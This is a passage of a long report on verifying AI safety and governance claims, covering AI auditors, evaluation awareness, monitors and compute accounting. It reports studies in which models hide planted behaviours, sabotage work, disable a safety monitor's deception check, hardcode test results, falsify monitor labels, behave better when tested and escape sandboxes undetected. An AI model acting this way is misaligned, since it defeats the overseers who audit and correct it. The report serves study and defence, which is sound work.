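Dickson also expected AI to help in a major way only once it became superintelligent, if at all. He accepted that AI would probably improve theorem proving, but thought that modelling and specification were the harder problems. The mathematical results of 2026 make proof a much smaller obstacle than it was when he wrote. But they are little evidence that AI can model a human body or mind, so most of his argument still holds.

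Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof is correct, an inspector has to know that it describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the match between the verified model and the actual system as part of the quality of the evidence. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't check this match. Attestation could help, but Dickson expects that intensive, continuous physical inspections would still be necessary and that leading developers would be unlikely to agree to them.

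### One approved design for many firms

A shared design would be a good answer to the shortage of auditors. If the 60 developers in the earlier example all put their AI behind the same approved guard, as the robot's designers did, most of their 1,200 important changes a year would need no new proof. Auditors would examine the guard once, then check that each firm was using it in conditions that matched the guard's world model. This would work only for the dangers the guard covered.

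Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar savings from shared specifications and verification tools. Ordinary safety tests must be repeated for every new system, but much of the cost of a specification is incurred only once. A small firm could use an approved design without employing its own experts in formal proof. Regulators and the public could also debate the specification openly, and rivals could check each other's certificates without trusting each other.

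Firms still have several reasons to refuse. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be "uncompetitive". Much of a general-purpose model's value comes from doing things that its developer never anticipated and nobody has specified. The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be formally verified. That fraction would largely determine how much revenue a firm gave up by accepting the design.

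A common design could also slow firms down. Hollander (2025) proposes a related method in which people ask an AI to design a limited machine for one task, such as driving a car, rather than to do the task itself. Every new version of the machine would need verifying again, using simulations and a safety case rather than a complete proof. Hollander concedes that tight competitive deadlines would allow only partial assurance. Firms might also reasonably worry about common flaws, since one mistake in a shared specification would affect all of them at once.

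These objections are weakest for narrow, safety-critical products. The operator of a power grid or the maker of a medical device already has to convince others that its equipment is safe, and it can describe what the equipment is supposed to do. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot would have to give up much more, and the guarantee would cover a much smaller share of what its product does.

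## Whether AI auditors catch what human auditors miss

General-purpose models are unlikely to come with a proof of safety any time soon, so auditors have to search them for faults. Researchers can test an auditor by planting faults in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds them. In these tests, AI auditors working alone have missed many of them. Human teams seem to have done better than AI auditors on the one puzzle that Anthropic gave to both, and one of the best results came from a person reading transcripts that an AI auditor had scored.

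### Success by tool and by training method

AuditBench is the broadest of these tests. The investigator agent succeeds if any of its ten final guesses matches the behaviour hidden in the model. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
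| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer. The second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and without those prompts the same tools added nothing.

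One of the hidden behaviours shows why user sampling works. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An investigator that only chatted with the model had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic, and rarely found the behaviour. But when the model had to write users' messages itself, it invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

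How the researchers trained the models mattered about as much as which tool the investigator used. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations showing it. They then trained the models to hide the behaviour by imitating answers that didn't reveal it, and for some models they also penalised answers that did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and imitation alone, and 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and penalties. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on the first group. On the second, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

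Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. The 58% for the best tool is an average over a mixture the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of the chance of catching a real problem.

### Why good tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests did not make the investigator more successful.

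The investigator often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it was checking ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, it caught a model that gives in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with plain chat. But it caught a model with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with plain chat.

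The third cause was a failure to draw the right conclusion. One model cheats at impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for looking inside a model, showed activity related to programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for the cheating.

This investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best. A better investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so current AI auditors could do considerably better on the same 56 models. But the planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training leaves recognisable traces inside a model. It isn't clear which of these opposing biases is larger.

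AuditBench also reports an unplanned discovery. An AI model scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts for unexpected behaviour and found that, in about a fifth of them, the altered models were adding made-up user replies to the end of their own answers. The researchers traced the fault to bad training data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. This is encouraging, although a fault this common isn't very well hidden.

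### People, AI auditors and both together

In 2025 Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to its own investigator agent, which succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and 42% of the time when the company pooled findings from many runs.

Three of the four human teams succeeded, compared with 42% for the agent, but four teams is a very small sample. If every team had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Anthropic had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the 42% may overstate how well it would do on a new one. An extra run of the agent needs far less human effort than another expert team.

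Anthropic's other two agents did better at narrower jobs. The one that builds tests distinguished models with a named behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The one that holds many conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many worrying transcripts for a person to review. A commenter on Anthropic's post complained that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and cheating on software tests.

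Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a person and an AI auditor working together. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two versions with no such training as controls. The AI auditor, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts. One of the researchers, who didn't know which models had been trained to sabotage, then had two hours to identify them.

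He got all five right, which coin flips would do about 3% of the time. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and a less than 50% chance that each innocent model was.

The AI auditor's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its transcripts also showed the other two committing sabotage. In one transcript, a model that had to fix a crashing safety monitor did so by making the monitor stop looking for deception. The scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged such behaviour, but the overall summaries omitted it and the averages hid it. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which looks the same as a clean result. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

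This was a failure of reporting more than of detection, and it should be fairly easy to fix, for example by reporting the worst transcripts along with the average. The innocent models also behaved worse than the Claude model customers were using at the time. Compared with that model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone. But a saboteur that tried to hide would be much harder for both the AI auditor and the person to catch.

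AI may already be better than humans at auditing the records of research, which is a different job from questioning a model. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors barely beat chance at telling sabotaged research from sound research, and that the best AI models probably did better.

A search by Anthropic shows both the value of AI readers and a way they can fail. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), AI agents searched in July for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic identified three incidents after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff preparing files for METR discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing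 a fourth incident.

Anthropic then ran a simple scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes each, one person would have needed more than 380 working years to read them. This search found no other cases as serious. No human team could have done it, but preparing files for an outside evaluator revealed the gap in the first search.

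### How many alarms would be real

An auditor that flagged everything would never miss a fault, so auditors must also be judged on their false alarms. AuditBench contains only faulty models, so it can't show how often its investigator would wrongly flag a sound one. The false alarm rate matters a great deal when real problems are rare, as it does for O'Keefe and Frazier's automated test for pathogen risks.

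Suppose an AI auditor catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of sound cases, and that 1% of cases are bad. Out of 1,000 cases:

- 10 are bad, and the auditor flags 8 of them.
- 990 are sound, and the auditor flags 99 of them.
- It therefore raises 107 alarms, of which 8 are right, or about 7.5%.

If a share *p* of cases are bad, and the auditor flags a share *s* of the bad cases and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of flagged cases that are bad is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table changes one input at a time.

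| Share of cases that are bad | Bad cases caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged | Alarms per 1,000 cases | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 107 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 109 | 9% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 18 | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% makes an auditor's alarms about six times as reliable, while catching nearly every bad case hardly makes them more reliable. Researchers testing whether AI auditors are useful should therefore measure false alarms at least as carefully as the bad cases caught.

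Even the AI auditor in the first row would save a great deal of work. If a full human audit takes twelve auditor-weeks, as assumed earlier, auditing all 1,000 cases would occupy about 261 people for a year, while following up 107 alarms would occupy about 28. But the two bad cases that the AI auditor missed would still pass, and a developer that had to stop work at every alarm would lose patience well before the last one, because only eight of the 107 would be real.

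A second auditor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates but its errors are independent, it will flag about 6 of the bad cases and 10 of the sound ones among the 107 already flagged, so roughly 39% of the remaining alarms will be right. If it is a copy that makes exactly the same errors, it will flag all 107 again and add no information.

### Models that behave differently when someone is testing them

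All of these detection rates hold only if the model behaves in an audit as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can cause an audit to find fewer problems than it should.

In a small experiment from November, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting where it often took forbidden shortcuts, and added one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

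If the runs are independent, an auditor who watches ten has a 98% chance of seeing at least one shortcut at the higher rate, but only a 52% chance at the lower rate. Getting back to 98% would take about 57 runs. An AI auditor can easily do that many, so it can compensate for a model that behaves better in tests, but no number of runs would expose a model that recognised every test and took no shortcuts in any of them. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Few real tests would be as easy to recognise as those in the experiment.

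Anthropic measures how often its models recognise a test. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 got a high score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know the audit is less reliable but can't correct for it.

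Models can also respond to who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, some of them famous AI researchers and some ordinary Americans. The differences were small on average. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just promised was 1.4 percentage points lower with the famous researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points lower, and Claude was about 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

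In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell. Older models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised her, but the newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, so an auditor reading that reasoning would now usually miss the effect. Auditors who log in with a safety organisation's email address may therefore see a slightly different model from the one the public sees. The shifts were not obviously harmful in the cases tested, and auditors could avoid much of the problem by using ordinary-looking accounts.

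On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. An AI auditor that relies on reading a model's reasoning will learn less as models write less of it.

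In another test, a monitor watched only what the models did as they tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. In the tests, models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

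Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Records of real use are good for this because they contain no test for the model to recognise. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. He is right about rare disasters, which an auditor would want to find before release. Auditors could use both methods, running staged tests before release and sampling real use afterwards to check whether the tests gave a fair picture.

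AISI interviewed 25 experts for a report it published in May. They disagreed about whether staged tests of misbehaviour mean anything, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Misbehaviour in such a test is probably stronger evidence than good behaviour, because a model that behaves well may have noticed the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. In later experiments, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

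Auditors can also measure the effect directly by running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did. If the results differ, the audit should report both sets of results.

### Auditors that share the model's faults

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), who work on Apollo Research's embedded evaluations, write that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They want independent evaluators to test whether the monitors can be trusted, instead of taking the developer's word for it.

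A monitor could fail because it has the same gaps as the model it watches. Two models with similar training may both misread the same piece of code, even if neither has bad intentions.

The more worrying possibility is that a monitor deliberately hides the other model's misbehavior. Models sometimes give false reports when they act as monitors. In the sabotage exercise, Treutlein and colleagues found that one of the two innocent models gave a clearly false and misleading report. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers misbehaving in tests, including one in which a model falsified the labels that an AI monitoring system relied on. Neither case shows that a model treats related models more leniently than unrelated ones.

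AuditBench doesn't show whether an AI auditor misses faults it shares with the model it audits, because its main results come from a Claude model investigating altered versions of Meta's Llama. A commenter on Anthropic's 2025 post suggested planting a fault in a Claude model and asking that model to audit copies of itself. Comparing its results with those of an unaltered Claude and a model from another company would show how much sharing the fault affects the audit.

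Even an honest AI auditor poses a further problem if the developer supplies it, because the developer can change its instructions, filters or version and outsiders may not notice. Human evaluators can grow too friendly with the staff they work beside, but a company can't retrain them overnight. When Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's own work, outsiders had to trust both the model and the company that ran it.

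Using a model from another supplier would deal with much of this. It would also reduce shared gaps, though probably not eliminate them, since developers learn from one another and train on much of the same text. But only a few companies make models good enough to audit the most advanced systems, and they compete with one another. OpenAI would be reluctant to let a model running on Anthropic's servers read its code. An outside auditor could run a competitor's model on isolated machines, or use a model with downloadable weights, which would be somewhat less capable but which nobody could alter remotely.

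Outsiders can test an AI auditor, whoever supplies it, by giving it records with planted faults, provided the supplier doesn't know which records those are. Rival states might do this with an auditor in a sealed facility. If the auditor reports only 20 of 50 planted faults, nobody should put much trust in its findings on the other records.

### A trial that would settle the question

A fair comparison would give the same models to people alone, AI auditors alone, and the two together, each with a realistic budget. Some of the models would be harmless, and the auditors wouldn't know how many. Treutlein and colleagues list three ways to make the harmful ones harder to catch: subtly poor work instead of obvious sabotage, training to hide bad intentions, and an ability to recognise tests. The AI auditors should include models related to those being tested as well as models from other companies.

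The trial would have to be much larger than any so far. Each group would need to examine about 80 faulty models to distinguish reliably between an auditor that catches 80% of faults and one that catches 60%. By the same arithmetic as for the pathogen test, showing that an auditor wrongly flags fewer than 1% of fault-free models would require it to examine about 300 of them without a false alarm.

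AI auditors could finish that work in days or weeks. Human auditors would need twelve auditor-weeks for each of 80 audits, which would occupy about 21 people for a year, well over half of METR's summer headcount, even without the innocent models. A smaller version could give the AI auditors the whole set and people a random part of it. The human results would be less precise, but the study would still be much better than one with four teams and one puzzle.

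Relying on planted faults would remain a weakness, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of. Using real incidents could partly address this. Anthropic knows of four cases of unauthorised access in its own records, and it could give the original transcripts to outside auditors and AI systems that had not heard about the cases, to see which of them find all four.

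## What each kind of check can and cannot establish

Detection rates show how often a check finds the faults it looks for. Anyone relying on a clean result also needs to know which claim the check addresses and which assumptions it depends on. Two example claims illustrate how the kinds of check differ. The first is that no training run above the agreed size took place last quarter, and the second is that a particular model will not help anyone build a weapon.

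Auditors might sign the claim about training runs, because Brundage and colleagues give almost the same statement as a sample conclusion for AAL-3, the second-highest Assurance Level. Auditors at the two lower levels could not detect undisclosed runs.

| Claim | Method | What it can establish | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | Human inspectors | The records and staff accounts they examined fit together | They know every site, and people who know of a violation will slip up or speak out |
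| Run size | AI auditors | The records supplied contain no sign of a large run | The records are genuine and complete |
| Run size | Chip and network checks | A record of work on monitored chips that the developer can't rewrite | The equipment is sound and covers every chip |
| Run size | Recomputation | Sampled jobs were what the developer declared | Both sides trust the machine, and the developer can't predict the sample |
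| Run size | Cryptographic proofs | The same, without a shared machine | The proof software has no flaws, and the developer committed to records of real work |
| Weapon help | Human inspectors | Safeguards exist and staff follow the procedures | The safeguards will stop attackers nobody has met yet |
| Weapon help | AI auditors | The tests they tried brought out no dangerous help | The tests resemble real attacks, and the model isn't hiding an ability |
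| Weapon help | Chip and network checks | The tested model is the one in use | Someone has tested it well |
| Weapon help | Recomputation | The declared training history is true | That history predicts behaviour |
| Weapon help | Cryptographic proofs | The model got a stated score on chosen tests | The tests measure the danger |

### A training run that someone wants to hide

Suppose a developer with 50,000 chips secretly trained a model using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the agreed limit, and declared the chip time as customer traffic. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an NVIDIA H100, the run took about 13% of the chips' time over a 90-day quarter.

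Inspectors with full access might well notice that more computing was used than customers had asked for, or that a group of engineers had nothing to show for three months' work. But they depend on what people tell them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report, notes that a government under inspection can often decide who is available for interview, and can make sure that anyone who knows about a violation is loyal or afraid. It describes a stronger arrangement in which a designated group of staff regularly travel to a neutral place and report in private, perhaps by giving a single yes-or-no answer that officials combine with everyone else's. Even then, the government could hide a violation from the whole group.

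An AI auditor could compare every log entry with customers' bills, which no inspector has time to do, but it would find nothing wrong if the developer had forged both consistently. Chip and network checks make forgery harder because they lock in the record as the work happens, but the developer could still label training as customer traffic.

Recomputation can test whether work labelled as customer traffic really was customer traffic. The verifier re-runs a stretch of the work on the declared model, which won't reproduce the recorded output if the label is false. If 13% of the work is mislabelled, 30 random checks have a 98% chance of including at least one mislabelled stretch. A cryptographic proof could test the same thing but would take much more computation.

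If the developer did the training in a building it never declared, the signed logs, re-runs and proofs from its known data centres would not reveal the run, even if they were all faultless.

### Showing that nothing is missing

A developer can prove that it trained a large model by producing the model, but proving that it didn't requires evidence about everything else it might have done. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. The state has no comparable way to prove that it has none.

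Computing power makes this problem easier because the supply is finite. If a verifier can account for enough of it, too little remains for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach compute accounting. The 50,000 chips supply 108 million chip-hours in a quarter. If the verifier confirms what the developer did with 97% of those chip-hours, the remaining 3.2 million could have supplied only about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the verifier would have to account for about 99.4%.

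Another option is to make a large training run impractical by wiring the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that can carry text but not the data exchanged in training. Inspectors could then check the cables without reading any code. But the outside links might have to be as slow as one megabit a second, and someone would have to make sure nobody rewired them.

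Neither approach covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as the limit on training gets lower, finding hidden computing would be the first part of an international agreement to fail. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

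Satellites can find large data centres. In one study, a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites. Whether that is good enough depends on how much computation an agreement allows, and proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

| Limit on one run | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power | What a satellite would probably see |
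|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | Cooling units like those on many shops and offices |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | Rows of large cooling towers |

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A developer might also spread a run of 10²⁷ operations over a hundred sites of 3,200 chips each, though this would probably be less efficient and would require many more people to keep quiet.

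Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for the buildings that house them. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search matters mainly for chips made before the agreement.

Small gaps can also add up. In the example, 4.7 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations in the declared data centre and 6 × 10²⁴ at a hidden site would together exceed the limit, although neither would alone. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, such as by allowing each part only half the overall limit.

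### A claim about what a model will do

Most of this evidence has little bearing on whether a model will help build a weapon. A flawless training record can establish how much compute and which data the developer used, but not how the model will answer a request nobody has made yet. A model well below the size limit might still give dangerous help.

Chip and network checks can still confirm that the testers examined the same model that customers use. Training records might also provide indirect evidence, for example that the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses. But another AI model may have written some of the training data and included information from its own training. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes tracing all such material as probably infeasible.

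The main evidence that a model will not give dangerous answers has to come from testing. One dangerous answer is enough to refute that claim, but testing cannot prove it, however many safe answers the model gives. A claim that a developer has not used its chips for some purpose is also negative, but a verifier can add up the developer's chip-hours and compare them with a known total. There is no such total for the requests people might make of a model.

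Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence. Testers would need about three million safe answers in a row to be 95% confident that a model helps with no more than one dangerous request in a million. AI auditors could send that many requests, but the calculation holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and a determined attacker will keep looking for a request that works.

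The Oxford report treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. For example, a developer might train a model to show a dangerous ability only after someone enters a secret password. Ordinary tests probably wouldn't reveal the ability, and even experts with full access might need a lot of time and computing power to find it.

Test results can also be incomplete. A UN scientific panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. If a model passes a noisy test half the time, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to share. If developers had to register each test before running it, outsiders could tell when a result was missing.

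### What each check gives away

Developers and governments often want to keep secret the evidence that would convince an outsider. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives two precedents. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspections because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have had to see civilian companies' trade secrets.

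The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants checks on AI to be trusted, visible and confidential. Meeting all three requirements is more realistic for the claim about training runs, because the verifier needs to learn only whether a total exceeded a limit. A sealed facility could handle the details.

Checking the weapons claim means questioning the model, and a government could use the questions to spy on a rival. For example, it might test whether the rival's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in the rival's military.

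The Oxford report recommends making the testing equipment and software as open as possible, so that outsiders can help find flaws, while keeping some test questions secret. Someone still has to check that the secret questions serve their stated purpose. Experts from neutral countries might do this, but both sides would have to trust them.

Even the location of chips can be sensitive, because armies may not want rivals to know where theirs are. One speculative solution is to put the chips in monitored containers that the owner can move to undisclosed places. A much simpler precaution is to avoid building AI data centres next to weapons sites, so that governments have less reason to keep inspectors out.

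### How layers combine

If two independent checks each catch 70% of violations, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they fail for the same reason, the second catches nothing the first missed, and 30% of violations get through.

Most pairs of checks probably fall in between. Suppose 20% of violations happen at undeclared sites that neither check covers, and each check independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% of all violations, but together they miss about 21%. Ten such checks would still miss 20%, while ten fully independent checks that each catch 70% would miss about six in a million.

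*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does a similar calculation for safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail in only one of ten billion cases. Such figures mean little until someone measures how much the failures overlap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often programs written by AI agents fail on the same test cases. They had agents write programs to the same specification, using different models and programming languages, and ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent. These shared failures often happened because part of the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Having three programs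 vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem when similar models write, defend and test software. By analogy, even AI auditors from different companies might all misread the same vague rule, such as one that doesn't say whether further training of an old model counts as a new run.

Extra verification methods help only if a cheater has to get past them. Suppose three methods together catch 99% of violations in declared data centres, but the only method for finding hidden sites detects 40% of them. A well-informed cheater will use a hidden site, so adding a fourth method inside the declared data centres will not make that cheater easier to catch.

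More checks also mean more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest claims, a verifier who acts on either alarm will wrongly flag about 10%. If 60 developers each make one honest claim a quarter, that is about 23 false alarms a year instead of 12. Acting only when both checks raise an alarm would reduce this to less than one a year, but would catch only 49% of violations. It is better to treat a single alarm as a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then, if necessary, moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause in computing.

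*Verification for International AI Governance* describes two ways to combine methods. One method can cover a specific weakness in another. For example, attackers with physical access might break a chip's security, so inspectors could monitor the chip from the factory onwards. Alternatively, independent methods can check the same thing in parallel. If a cheater has a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past the other, the chance of getting past both is 1%.

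The report suggests running chip-based and network-based checks in parallel, which would give two separate records of the same work. But in both designs, a jointly verified data centre examines the underlying data. If they shared one data centre, a flaw there could defeat both, so multiplying their failure rates would make the combination look safer than it is.

At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues try to avoid such shared weaknesses by using several independently selected audit teams with no dependencies in common, while other testers attack the verification system itself. The whistleblower rewards at this level are particularly useful because whistleblowers can expose hidden sites, which equipment in known data centres can't detect.

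Human and technical checks work well together because they usually fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip, for example, doesn't make an engineer less likely to report a violation. The checks aren't completely independent, though, since a government that can break the hardware may also be good at keeping its staff quiet.

### When a certificate misleads

Even an accurate check can do harm if people conclude too much from it. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen warns about "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". She discusses a New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools and specifies how the audits must measure bias. The results make organisations easier to compare, but the audits are poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination, and people still disagree about whether the chosen measure is informative.

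A certificate for a training run could cause the same confusion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer exceeded the size limit. If two independent checks that each catch 70% of violations find nothing, the reader should lower that estimate to about 1%. If both checks miss the same violations, the estimate should be about 3%.

Suppose the reader also thinks there is a 10% chance that the model would help build a weapon. Unless smaller models are less likely to help, the certificate is no reason to change that estimate. A reader who lowers it to 1% because of the certificate is making a mistake, even though the certificate is accurate.

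Experience in other industries partly supports this worry. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each work as specified interact in unexpected ways, which engineers may miss if they define the system too narrowly. Similarly, an AI developer could have valid certificates for its chips, training runs and test scores, while the danger comes from customers combining the model with other tools.

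This is a good argument against broad labels such as "verified safe", but a weak one against the checks themselves. A favourable report from human inspectors can also mislead people, and it may be harder to tell exactly what the report claims. A certificate could state its claim and assumptions next to the result.

Bogen recommends deciding on the goal before choosing a method. Open-ended exploration is better for finding new risks, while precise measurements are better for deciding whether a rule applies. A regulator worried about weapons should therefore pay for open-ended testing even if the developer has a complete and accurate record of its training runs.

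## Whether the checks can be ready in time and reach every developer

Human inspectors can start as soon as a developer lets them in, and AI auditors as soon as someone gives them records to read. Checks that don't depend on the developer's goodwill are further from ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey posted on 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on. The lack of tools therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes one much more expensive and probably less likely.

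### What the published estimates depend on

IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a publicly backed programme to develop checks built into AI chips. The table compares IFP's estimate with others.

| Source | What would be ready | Time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest Assurance Levels | Possibly early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 | Investment begins soon |
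| UN Scientific Advisory Board, June 2025 | Hardware checks that rival states could use | Two years at best; never, according to the most pessimistic experts | Tens of millions of dollars, in the best case |
| *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025 | Checks on rules for computing in data centres | A few years | Serious effort |
| IFP | A mature prototype of checks built into chips | Three years | About $30 million |

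Most of these estimates count from when the work is funded, and so far hardly anyone has funded it. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton estimated in August 2026 that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. He counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. Milton runs Amodo, a company that develops these tools, so he has an interest in saying that the field needs money. But even his higher figure of £15 million (about $20 million), spread over several years and many designs, is at the low end of what the UN brief's optimists wanted for a single concentrated effort, so their two-year estimate remains untested.

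*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. If Milton's count is roughly right, though, few of them can be building the equipment full time.
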